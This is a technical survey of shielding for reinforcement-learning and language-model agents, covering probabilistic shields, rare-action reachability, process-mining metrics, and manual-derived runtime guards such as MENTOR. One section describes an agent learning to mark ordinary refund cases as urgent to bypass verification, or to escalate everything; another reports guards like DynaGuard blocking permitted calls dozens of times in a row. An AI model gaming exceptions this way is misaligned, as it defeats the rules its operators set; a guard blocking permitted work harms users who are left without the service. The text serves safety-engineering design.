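A shield that blocks every action with any chance of leading to a violation may leave the agent with almost nothing to do. On an icy path beside lava, for example, every step might end in a fall. A *probabilistic shield* instead permits actions whose risk is low enough. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

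$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of an eventual violation that any policy can achieve from the next state $s'$. The shield permits actions whose risk does not exceed a threshold, or the least risky ones if none qualifies.

Suppose each step on the ice has a 10% chance of sliding the agent one tile toward the lava. A step right beside the lava has a risk of at least 0.1. One tile further away, the agent would have to slide twice in a row, so the risk is at least 0.01, and another tile away it is at least 0.001. A lower risk threshold therefore keeps the agent further from the lava.

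The paper tests thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a similar icy cliff in an extended version of MiniGrid, with five training runs for each setting. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for falling into lava. With either shield, it earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling throughout training. In another task, where the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, it learned the task with a shield whose threshold was zero and failed to learn it without a shield.

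### How small risks add up

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole episode. The formula assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but at the next step the shield permits a new risk. If an agent takes 100 actions that each have a 1% chance of causing a violation, each can meet a threshold of 0.01, but the agent breaks the rule in $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of episodes.

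Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield can't always enforce a nonzero limit on violations without interfering with safe agents, even if it keeps count of the risks taken so far. Suppose chance sends the agent to room A or room B, each half of the time. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that always causes a violation, and the limit is a violation in 50% of episodes. An agent that uses the dangerous exit in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but one that uses it in both causes a violation in every episode. When an agent in A heads for the dangerous exit, the shield can't determine from its behaviour so far what it would have done in B. Blocking the agent might interfere with a safe one, but permitting the dangerous exit in both rooms would break the limit. This conflict disappears when the limit is zero, which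 is why the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues could be both safe and minimally restrictive.

Heck and colleagues describe three responses:

- A *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible wherever chance did not take it. It always keeps the limit, but in the example it blocks both dangerous exits.
- An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it permits both dangerous exits and so can exceed the limit.
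- A *saturated* shield permits as much as it can without exceeding the limit. It might permit the dangerous exit in A and block the one in B, or the reverse.

To approach a saturated shield, their algorithm starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then goes through choices that agents have made, either in old logs or during use, and adds each one if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The order matters, because adding an unimportant choice early can leave too little allowable risk to add a better one later. The algorithm must update the shield only between episodes, since updates within an episode can let the total risk exceed the limit.

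The table shows results from two simulated drone delivery tasks, with a limit of 20% and an agent trained without regard for safety. The second task has a much larger state space. For each task, the first figure is the share of episodes with a violation, and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% / 100% | 91.2% / 100% |
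| Only the safest actions | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 16.0% |
| Limit on the risk added by each action | 24.0% / 100% | 13.9% / 91.5% |
| Built up during use | 16.0% / 53.8% | 19.7% / 73.3% |
| Built up from logs | 20.0% / 65.6% | 20.0% / 74.3% |

The limit on each action worked very well in the second task but had no effect in the first, and a builder could not have known this without measuring the total risk. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as permitting only the safest actions. The shields built step by step stayed within the limit while allowing far more actions, but they need an exact model of the environment and usually tens of thousands of recorded choices.

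Another solution is to make the agent declare its plans. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the agent a *violation budget*, the probability of a violation that it is still allowed. Before each step, the agent divides this budget among the possible next states, and the average must not exceed its current budget. In the example with two rooms, an agent with a budget of 0.5 could assign 1 to room A and 0 to room B, which would let it use the dangerous exit in A but not in B. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the agent's division of the budget reveals what it would do in the other room.

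A budget also permits occasional risks that a threshold on single actions would always block. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which the best safe policy takes a risky action exactly half the time. A conventional shield blocks that action and loses all the reward it would have earned. The *PROSH* method works without a model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the agent's learned estimate of future costs.

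### Shields that learn the risks

Builders often know what an action can lead to but not how likely each outcome is. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the agent counts outcomes while it trains. Every 1,000 episodes, the program uses these counts to estimate a range for each probability and computes a new shield. Suppose the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the builder tolerates 20%. A *robust* shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses 10% and allows it.

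A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to relax it. Suppose an action's true risk is 15%. To show that the risk is below 20%, the agent must estimate it to within 5 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, this takes about 740 tries for 95% confidence. The agent can't make those tries while the shield blocks the action, and making them without the shield would cause about 110 accidents.

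Brorholt and colleagues let the agent choose among all actions, including blocked ones, at a random 5% of steps, which is similar to loosening the refund graph. When they limited these random choices to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of five test tasks. The random steps did not make training much more dangerous. In most tasks, the learning shield led to about as many violations as a shield that used the true probabilities from the start.

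The "gravity" task shows how much reward an agent can lose by being cautious. The agent earns more by visiting checkpoints closer to a gravity well, where it is more likely to crash. The shields had a risk threshold of 5%.

| Shield | Average reward of the final policy | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Robust, with ranges that narrow quickly | 8.27 | 3.9% |
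| Robust, with wider ranges that carry a statistical guarantee | −2.56 | 0% |

The difference between 19.86 and 8.27 comes from not knowing the probabilities. No variant was best everywhere. In an aircraft task, robust shields produced less safe policies than optimistic ones. The agent had found a mediocre route early and explored it well, so that route's estimated risk was lower than that of safer routes with little data. The shield then kept the agent on the mediocre route.

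Update frequency also had a large effect. In a task where an ant must walk around a predator, the final reward was −10.46 with updates every 500 episodes and 6.17 with updates every 1,500. Each update changes which actions are available, so the agent has to adapt. In several tasks, reward fell after the first update.

Making a shield look further ahead also makes it stricter. In one task, the agent chooses between two roads at the start and stays on the chosen road for 100 steps. A shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the more rewarding road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in a violation. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the agent took the safe road and had no violations, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

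If a simulator is available, the agent can collect the data there, where accidents do no harm. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times before training and built robust shields from the results. With too few samples, the probability ranges in one Pac-Man task were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the shields stayed within the limit and the rewards approached those of an agent with a known model. Shields that used a single best estimate for each probability often earned high rewards, but they frequently broke the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate.

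### Matching strictness to the cost of an error

How strict the restriction should be depends mainly on how much harm a violation does and how much the builder trusts the model, including its list of actions that some cases need.

| | Trusted model | Doubtful model |
|---|---|---|
| **Violations do serious harm** | Block them completely. If the agent then can't do the task, set a limit on the risk of a whole episode. | Use a robust shield, collect data in a simulator, and relax the shield only as far as the data justify. |
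| **Violations only waste time** | Use a strict mask throughout. | Start with a strict mask and loosen it gradually. |

A builder should make this choice separately for each rule. In the refund shop, "no refund before verification" belongs in the top left cell, because the rule is certain and breaking it costs money. The order of the other steps belongs in the bottom right cell if it comes from logs that may lack rare cases. A builder who is unsure about a single action should also consider the harm of wrongly blocking it. The graph should allow *escalate* even if nobody is certain it will be needed, because an unnecessary escalation takes a few minutes of an employee's time, whereas blocking a necessary one leaves the customer's problem unsolved.

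## Keeping rare but necessary actions reachable

An agent may fail to escalate because the workflow graph has no edge for that step, or because the agent never learned to take a step the graph allows. Adding an edge helps only in the first case, so the builder has to find out why the agent doesn't escalate.

| How the agent loses the action | What the logs show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded case contained it | No edge in the graph and none in the source data | Add edges from written rules, and let the agent escalate from any state |
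| A threshold removed it | An edge in the source data but not in the graph | Apply the threshold to each action separately, and have an expert read the rare edges |
| Training hardly ever reaches its situation | An edge in the graph, but few visits to the state before it | Start episodes in that state, or train on rare cases more often |
| Training made it improbable | Many visits to that state, but almost no attempts | Mask invalid actions during training, or choose the action for the agent in some episodes |

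For this diagnosis, the training log must record both how often the agent took each action and how often it visited states where that action was allowed. The action count alone can't distinguish an agent that never reaches those states from one that reaches them but doesn't choose the action, because the count is near zero in both cases.

When an action fails in some states, training can also make it less likely in states where it would work, a problem called valid action suppression. Rewards for partial progress can have a similar effect. *RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from an agent's current attempts at a task and rewards each action for bringing the agent closer to an observed success. This raised a small language model's success rate on household tasks from 50.0% to 62.8%. But a state from which no attempt has yet succeeded gets a value of zero, so the agent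 loses reward for moving there from a promising state, even if an untried route from there leads to success.

Once an action's probability has fallen to 0.0001, the agent tries it about once in 10,000 visits, so more visits alone will fix the problem only slowly. The builder can choose the action for the agent in some episodes and train the agent with an off-policy algorithm.

### How many cases a log needs

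Suppose one case in 1,000 needs a certain branch. If the cases are independent, the probability that none of $n$ recorded cases, or *traces*, contains the branch is $(1-0.001)^n$. For 1,000 traces, this is 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing the branch at least once, the builder needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

traces. Most procedures have several rare branches. If there are ten, each needed independently in 0.1% of cases, 1,000 traces have only a 1% chance of containing them all, and 2,995 traces have a 60% chance. The odds can be worse still if rare cases come in clusters, for instance after a software fault, because a log from an ordinary month may then contain none.

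Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once or twice. Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, apply this idea to event logs, treating each activity, edge or complete path as a species. If the log contains $S$ different paths, of which $f_1$ occur once and $f_2$ occur twice, the estimated total is

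$$S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

An invented log of 1,000 cases contains nine different paths, three of which occur once and one twice. The estimated total is $9 + 9/2 = 13.5$ paths, so the log probably lacks a third of them. A related formula gives only a 0.3% chance that the next case follows a new path. Both results can hold because the missing paths are rare, but the number of missing paths is more relevant to a builder worried about rare actions. *SpeciAL4PM* (Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues, 2024) provides software that calculates such estimates and the number of further cases needed to reach a chosen level of completeness.

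These estimates can be falsely reassuring. In a log with 980 refunds and 20 escalations, no path occurs exactly once, so the formula gives an estimate of zero for what is missing. Another formula estimates the chance that the next visit to a state will reveal a new step as $w(w+1)/(n(n-1))$, where $w$ is the number of different steps seen in $n$ visits. After *check*, this gives about 6 in a million. But a log of this size would miss a branch needed in 0.1% of cases more than a third of the time. If a branch doesn't appear in 1,000 traces, we can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of cases need it.

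One trace is enough to add an edge to the graph, but not to teach the agent when to take that edge. If the only escalated case involved an expensive order, a foreign address and a disputed payment, the agent can't tell from the trace which of these made a human necessary. It has to learn this from further cases. If escalations made up 0.1% of cases, an agent choosing actions at random in the full refund graph would need 12,000 episodes on average to reach its first successful escalation.

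### Fitness and precision

Even when the log contains a rare branch, the usual quality measures may favour deleting it. *Fitness* measures how much of the observed behaviour a graph can replay, and *precision* measures how little else it allows. One way to calculate both comes from van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*. For fitness, a program matches each trace with the closest path through the graph and counts the steps on which they disagree:

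$$\text{fitness} = 1 - \frac{\text{disagreements}}{\text{steps in the log} + \text{traces} \times \text{steps in the graph's shortest path}}$$

To calculate precision, the program replaces each trace with the closest path through the graph. At each step, it counts the different next steps that appear in these paths after the same earlier steps, and divides that count by the number of next steps the graph allows. It then averages these ratios.

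In an example log of 100 five-step traces, 98 end with *refund, close* and two with *escalate, close*. The refund graph also allows the agent to close a case early, which never happens in this log. With the escalate edge, the graph replays every trace, so fitness is 1. The ratios at the five steps are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, which average 0.73.

Without the edge, the closest path to an escalation trace closes the case right after the check, which leaves one disagreement in each of the two traces. The shortest path in the graph is *look up, close*, so fitness is $1 - 2/(500 + 100 \times 2) = 0.997$. The graph now allows two steps after *check*, and the adjusted traces contain both, so the ratio at that point rises from 2/3 to 1. The ratio averages 0.80 over all 498 steps.

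| | With the escalate edge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund cases replayed | 98 of 98 | 98 of 98 |
| Escalation cases replayed | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Fitness | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| F-score (harmonic mean of the two) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

A builder who picked the graph with the higher F-score would delete the edge. Deleting it hardly lowers fitness, because fitness averages over all steps and the traces that no longer fit the graph still match it on most of their steps. In an example from van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, a model in which every reimbursement request is rejected has a fitness of 0.8 on a log of 1,391 requests, although 461 of them ended in payment.

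A gain in precision is weak evidence that the deleted steps were errors. *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* (2017) notes that removing activities from a log tends to raise precision whichever ones are removed. When *Discovering Relaxed Sound Workflow Nets using Integer Linear Programming* (2017) tested filters on logs whose true behaviour was known, filtering out infrequent behaviour also removed some genuine behaviour. Filtering doesn't guarantee a precise graph either. In an example from *Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered From Event Data* (2021), dropping the rarest third of the distinct traces produces a graph that replays 60 of 66 cases but, because it contains loops, also allows infinitely many unrecorded sequences.

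A better threshold checks each action separately. Mannel and van der Aalst (2022), in *Discovering Process Models with Long-Term Dependencies while Providing Guarantees*, describe an algorithm that accepts an ordering constraint if it allows a large enough share of all traces. In one of their examples, a constraint that completely blocks an action used in 10 of 100 traces still allows 90% of the traces, so it passes any threshold up to that level. They therefore propose scoring a constraint by the action it treats worst:

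$$\min_a \frac{\text{traces containing } a \text{ that the constraint allows}}{\text{traces containing } a}$$

The minimum covers every action the constraint mentions. The constraint in their example now scores 0, as would a constraint that blocked *escalate* in the refund shop, because it would allow neither of the two traces that contain the action. However, an employee's one-off mistake gets the same protection as a rare but necessary action, so someone who knows the procedure still has to tell them apart.

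### Adding edges that no trace contains

Changing the threshold can't recover a branch that is absent from the log. Leemans, Fahland and van der Aalst explain that an algorithm working from an incomplete log must either exclude the missing behaviour or include it and risk guessing wrong. Written rules reduce this guesswork. If the policy tells employees to transfer requests they can't settle themselves, the builder can add an edge to *escalate* before any transfer has occurred, and the policy also states when to use it.

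Written rules have gaps too, so the builder can let the agent escalate from every open state. In the refund graph, this gives the agent three options instead of two after *look up* and after *verify*. An agent choosing at random then follows the right path once in 27 tries instead of once in 12, and its average wait for the first successful escalation rises from 600 to 1,350 episodes. But the agent gains a permitted way out of unforeseen cases, provided that someone is available to take them over.

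The graph can also grow from experience. The incident graph of Zhu and colleagues gains links from successful investigations, gives more weight to links on successful paths, and can let the weights of unused links decay. They turned decay off when testing how the graph grows, and they warn that reinforcement may concentrate on the busiest parts of a graph. Decay is risky for rare branches because their links can lose most of their weight between uses. If weights fell by 10% after every 100 cases, a link needed once in 1,000 cases would lose 65% of its weight before it was needed again.

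These weights only guide a search. When a graph strictly limits which actions are allowed, a person should approve each addition, because a successful outcome doesn't prove that the steps were permitted. For example, an unverified refund can still leave the customer satisfied. The approval workload seems manageable, since the system added about three links per investigation.

### Training more often on rare cases

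If the graph has the edge but the agent rarely meets a case that needs it, the builder can change the mix of training cases. Suppose a simulator can create escalation cases on demand and the builder uses them for half of all episodes. An agent choosing at random in the full refund graph then waits 24 episodes for its first successful escalation, instead of 600. If the escalation episodes start just after the check, the agent only has to pick *escalate* from three options and then close the case, which cuts the wait to six episodes. Some escalation episodes must still start from the beginning so that the agent learns to reach that point. The simulator must also set the workflow state correctly, including whether the customer is verified.

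Changing the mix of training cases can distort the agent's judgement. Suppose a warning appears in every escalation case and in 10% of ordinary cases, and the agent has no other way to tell them apart. In the real mix, with 2% escalations, only 17% of cases with a warning need a human. In a training mix with 50% escalations, that share rises to 91%, so the agent would learn to escalate whenever it saw a warning.

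The standard correction, *importance sampling*, multiplies each case's influence on learning by its true probability divided by its probability in training. Here, escalation cases get a weight of $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$ and ordinary cases a weight of $0.98/0.5 = 1.96$. The agent sees many escalations but learns to act as if they occurred at their real frequency. If a missed escalation does more harm than an unnecessary one, the reward should reflect that.

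*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) applies this correction to events that happen regardless of the agent's actions. Its algorithm also adjusts how often the simulator produces the event, according to how much the event contributes to the total future reward. The first tests used small random environments in which the event had a probability of 0.001 per step. For each step of the algorithm, a standard learner took 2,300 steps, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the event, but its estimates were still less accurate.

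The larger of the two tests simulated a telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link failed about once every 1,460 days. The algorithm made failures more frequent, at about one per link every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the standard learner's estimate fluctuated widely and took much longer to settle. In both tests, the algorithm only estimated the value of a fixed policy, so the results do not show whether an agent would learn to prepare for failures.

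In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to agents that learn what to do. Their agent decides which server near a mobile user runs the user's application, and whether to keep a backup copy on another server. The agent is penalized at every step for keeping a backup, which is useful only if the main server fails, an event with probability 0.01. They trained the agent in a simulator with extra failures, using weights to correct for them, then tested it with failures at their natural rate.

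One comparison agent could also place backups but trained at the natural failure rate. The agent trained with extra failures had lower average costs, and much lower costs during failures. With nine possible server locations, its costs were higher during normal operation because it stored and moved backups. In one state, a version of the algorithm assigned values of −15 to a backup on another server, −75 to no backup, and −81 to a backup on the same server as the application. Being able to place backups was therefore not enough for the comparison agent, because it rarely experienced the failures that would have shown their value.

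Both methods need a simulator and the true frequency of the rare event. They also limit how far the sampling rate can move, because extreme rates produce very large weights. If an event with a true probability of 1% made up 99% of the training cases, each ordinary case would have a weight of 99, and a few unusual ones could dominate an update. Both methods also assume that the event doesn't depend on the agent's actions. When a rare situation arises only through the agent's earlier actions, starting episodes in that situation works better.

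### When an exception becomes a way round the rule

Every exception edge is also a potential way around the rule. Suppose the shop allows unverified refunds in urgent cases, and the agent decides which cases are urgent. If marking a case as urgent leads to reward sooner than verifying the customer, the agent will learn to mark ordinary cases as urgent too.

The condition for an exception should depend on something the agent can't change, such as a manager's approval in a separate system. It is safer to have the exception lead to a person. The escalate edge lets the agent hand the case to someone else but doesn't let it pay an unverified customer.

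An agent can still misuse escalation by handing over all its difficult work, and whether it does so depends on the reward. Let $p$ be the probability that a case needs a human, and let $v$ be the reward for escalating a case that doesn't. Correct handling earns 1, and refunding a case that needed a human earns 0. Escalating then has the higher expected reward if

$$p + (1-p)v > 1-p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1-v}{2-v}$$

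The agent should escalate when $p$ is above one half if $v = 0$, and when it is above one third if $v = 0.5$. If the shop gives full reward for every case that a human eventually settles, $v$ is 1 and the agent never loses by escalating. The reward for an unnecessary escalation should therefore reflect the cost of the employee's time. The shop can also monitor the escalation rate. At 2%, it should expect about 20 escalations per 1,000 cases, and 40 would be a reason to read some of them.

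Even with these safeguards, if an exception permits the harmful action itself and no program can check the exception's condition, the builder should leave the edge out of the workflow graph and have a person carry out the action.

### Auditing the graph and the agent

Before putting the agent to use, the builder can look for lost actions in four steps:

1. Replay successful cases that played no part in building the graph.
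2. List every step the graph rejects. Someone who knows the policy should decide whether each is a missing edge, an employee's mistake or a recording error.
3. For each edge, count how often training reached the state before it, how often the agent took it, and how often the episode then succeeded.
4. Test the agent's success on each rare kind of case separately.

The replay can miss rare branches, just as the original log can. If the builder draws the graph from 1,000 cases and replays another 1,000, a branch needed in 0.1% of cases still has a 14% chance of being absent from both. The builder should also compare the graph with the written rules.

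The counts in the third step show which remedy to use. About 200 of every 10,000 training episodes with the natural mix are escalation cases. If the agent completed the check in only three of them, it needs more practice in that situation. If it completed the check in 180 and escalated in two, it had the opportunity to escalate, but training had made that action unlikely.

A random test set is inefficient for the fourth step. Among 1,000 random cases, about 20 need an escalation, and a branch needed in 0.1% of cases appears about once. Collecting 100 examples of that branch would take about 100,000 random cases, but a simulator can produce them directly. If the agent handles all 100 correctly, its failure rate on such cases is below 3% with 95% confidence. When the builder doesn't know which situations cause failures, a program can search for them. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach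 to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents two algorithms that learn to steer simulations toward failures and then use weights to correct the estimated failure rate. On a control task, their estimates were more accurate than those of several other methods.

An overall score can rank the wrong agent first even when the test set is large. Suppose one agent succeeds in 99% of ordinary cases and 40% of escalation cases, while another succeeds in 99.9% of ordinary cases and never escalates. If 2% of cases require escalation, the first agent scores 97.8% overall and the second 97.9%. The builder should therefore set a minimum success rate for each kind of case before comparing overall scores.

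## Applying the restriction to language-model agents

The refund agent in the examples so far picks from six actions, but a language-model agent acts by writing text. To issue a refund, it writes a *tool call*, a line that names a function in the company's software and gives its arguments, such as an order number, amount and destination. The model produces this line one token at a time, and another program then executes the call.

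An agent may have only a few tools, but their arguments can be any text, so a program can't list all the allowed calls in advance. Instead, it has to test the arguments against a rule, such as "the destination must be the original payment method". The workflow state is also harder to track because part of it is in prose. For example, only the customer's message shows whether they agreed to a charge. The rules usually come from a manual for human employees, which someone has to translate into code before a program can enforce them.

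### Checking a model's steps during training

ComfyUI is a program in which users build image and video pipelines by connecting components called nodes. Each connection must join compatible types of data, and one wrong connection can stop the whole pipeline from running. In *ComfySearch*, Su, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to build such pipelines one edit at a time. A validator checks whether each edit is well formed and fits the pipeline built so far. If an edit fails either check, the pipeline stays as it was, and the model receives an error message and can propose a repair.

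The model was first trained to imitate worked examples that included the validator's messages, and then trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows results, in per cent, on the "complex" tasks in the ComfyBench benchmark.

| Version | Pipelines that run | Pipelines that do what the user asked |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| With reinforcement learning | 66.6 | 38.0 |
| With reinforcement learning and validator | 88.3 | 73.0 |
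| Full system | 91.6 | 76.6 |

The validator made a much larger difference than reinforcement learning did. The full system also tries alternative edits, and is meant to do so mainly where the model has become less certain. But with the published settings, its formula gives a branching probability between 0.57 and 0.67 however much the model's certainty changes. This is always above the threshold of 0.5, so the system would branch at every step until it used up its budget.

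A softer method changes only the reward. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, give the model a planning request $x$ and measure how much its answer $y$ depends on the constraints in that request, such as a budget. They delete the constraints to get a second request $x_{\setminus C}$ and compare the model's output probabilities for the two:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x_{\setminus C})\big]$$

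$R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct plan and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is a small weight, and the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The extra reward is therefore higher the more the constraints change the model's answer.

This term measures how much the constraints change the probabilities of the model's answers, not whether those answers obey the constraints. Suppose the model is equally likely to plan a flight or a train journey when the request has no constraints. If adding "no flights" raises the probability of either option to 90%, the divergence is 0.37 nats, so only the task reward favours the train.

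On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests with several constraints each, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of fully correct plans from 2.2% to 45.0%, and adding the extra reward raised it to 56.1%. Qi and colleagues warn that the divergence has no upper limit, so a model might learn to exaggerate it. They therefore penalize the model for moving too far from the original. When they raised $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.01 on another benchmark, accuracy fell far below that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

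### What remains when enforcement stops

Neither experiment shows whether a language model trained under enforcement keeps following the rules without it. Su and colleagues kept the validator on when they tested their system. The game agents described earlier failed when researchers removed their masks. The pipeline model might do better because, unlike those agents, it can propose invalid edits and learn from the error messages. Testing this would require switching the validator off.

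Qi and colleagues' model plans without a checker, so what it learned from rewards does persist. But nothing blocked its mistakes during training either, so the result provides little evidence about how a model performs once enforcement is removed. The skill also transferred poorly to TripCraft, a harder travel benchmark, where the trained model produced fully correct plans in 1.1% of cases, compared with 0% for the original model and 0.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

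An agent that combined GPT-4 with an external constraint solver reached 93.3% on a version of TravelPlanner that also required gathering the travel information. It averaged 245 seconds per request, while the trained model took about 10. When a program can express the constraints exactly, checking them at run time seems more reliable than depending on what a model has learned.

### Turning a travel manual into rules

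Many companies use language models that they can't retrain, so they have to apply restrictions while the agent runs. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, build a shield for such agents from a written manual. Their main example is a manual for booking business trips with three rules:

- Check the distance before any booking.
- Do not book a flight for a distance under 500 km.
- Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

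A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

MENTOR writes rules about order in temporal logic, with the operators introduced earlier. For a trip from $x$ to $y$, the first two rules become

$$\neg(\text{train}(x,y) \lor \text{flight}(x,y))\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{distance checked}(x,y)$$

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{under 500 km}(x,y) \to \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{flight}(x,y)\big)$$

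An agent could satisfy both formulas by booking nothing. A third formula therefore requires that a booking for the requested route eventually succeeds. The shield tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

The rule about business class concerns an argument of the call:

$$\text{class} = \text{business} \;\to\; \text{business allowed}(h,x,y)$$

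Here $h$ is the history of the case. The right-hand side is true only if the history records both an urgent reason and the lack of an economy seat. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, checks the proposed arguments and can find permitted replacements.

Three language-model agents do the translation. The first writes the formulas. The second reads the manual, invents sequences of tool calls and labels each as compliant or not. A conventional program then compares these labels with the formulas' results. When they differ, the first agent either corrects its formulas or disputes the label, and the third agent settles any remaining disagreement. Agreement between formulas and labels is evidence that the translation is right but doesn't prove it, since the first two agents may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

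### Marking calls as unsafe or progressing

Software turns the temporal rules into a game in which the agent chooses a tool call and the environment chooses the result. Each position in the game records which requirements the agent still has to meet. An algorithm then marks a call as *unsafe* if it breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable, much like the dead-end removal described earlier. It marks a call as *progressing* if it brings the agent closer to meeting one of these remaining requirements.

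At the start of the Toronto case, every booking is unsafe, as is ending the task, while checking the distance is a progressing action. Once the check returns 700 km, booking a flight becomes a progressing action, but ending the task remains unsafe until a booking succeeds. The agent may also make safe calls that bring no progress, such as checking the distance again.

The game needs structured facts, so a separate language model, the *labeler*, extracts them from prose. It turns the user's request into a record with the two cities, the class set to "business" and urgency set to "false". It also assigns each text result one of a few fixed labels, such as "at least 500 km". The shield then makes its decisions by fixed rules.

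In the example, the shield blocks the agent's first two attempts to book because the agent hasn't checked the distance. The agent then checks it and tries to book business class. A flight is now allowed, but the argument rule blocks business class. The solver finds that "economy" satisfies the rule, and the agent's next booking goes through.

### Why blocking needs advice

When the shield blocks a call, it sends the agent the relevant sentence from the manual and a specific call that the rules permit. The suggested call may be a missing earlier step or the same call with corrected arguments. If the agent makes a safe call that doesn't advance the task, the shield executes it and adds a reminder of what still needs to be done.

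Without such advice, an agent that has just had a call blocked often repeats it for lack of a better idea. AgentSpec, a system that enforces fixed rules, blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs of one task, and in five of those runs the agent never booked any flight. In another task, DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call, blocked 50 calls in a row because the agent had not asked the user for confirmation, which the manual did not require for those calls. DynaGuard gave its reason each time, but its input included only the calls that had been carried out, not those it had blocked, so the exchange made no progress.

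Such a guard can do more harm than good. On one set of office tasks, the open model Qwen3 succeeded in 62% of runs without a guard and 34% with DynaGuard.

### Changing the probabilities of tokens

Some small models do not follow the shield's instructions. In one task, Llama 3.1 had to check an inventory before giving food to a patient with low magnesium. When it tried to give milk, the shield blocked the action and returned an instruction to check the inventory first. The model made other calls, tried the milk again and never treated the patient.

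If the builder can access the model's token probabilities, MENTOR can act before the model finishes writing the call. It gives probability zero to a token in a tool name if every way of completing the name would be unsafe. Tokens that lead toward a progressing call get extra probability:

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \tau \text{ is masked}\\ p(\tau) + \eta\, b_\tau & \text{if } \tau \text{ leads to a progressing call}\\ p(\tau) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

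Anand and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.5. The counter $b_\tau$ starts at 1 and rises each time the agent makes some other call instead.

Suppose the agent knows that Chicago is 700 km away, and its next token is "check" with probability 0.6, "book" with 0.3 or "done" with 0.1. The mask removes "done", and the boost raises "book" to 0.8. After rescaling, "book" has a probability of $0.8/1.4 \approx 57\%$. If the agent checks the distance again and then faces the same choice, the boost doubles and the probability of "book" rises to $1.3/1.9 \approx 68\%$.

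The shield still has to check the finished call because it restricts each argument separately while the model writes, and the model can combine two individually acceptable values into a forbidden call. The method also depends on how a model formats its tool calls, so a builder has to adapt it for each model. With this method, Llama 3.1 checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.

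### How reliably the agents followed the manuals

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as solved only if all five runs succeeded. This measure is demanding, since an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs would pass all five only 59% of the time. It suits repeated office work, where a company needs the same procedure to work every day.

The table shows the percentage of tasks on which all five runs succeeded, for two proprietary models with and without written advice. All four groups of tasks come from the MANTRA benchmark. "Operations" covers office procedures such as software installation, and "Sneaky Sasquatch" includes the patient who needed magnesium.

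| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with shield | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so the smallest gains may be due to chance, but all eight differences are in the same direction. Even with the shield, GPT-5.4 mini failed at least once on most retail tasks.

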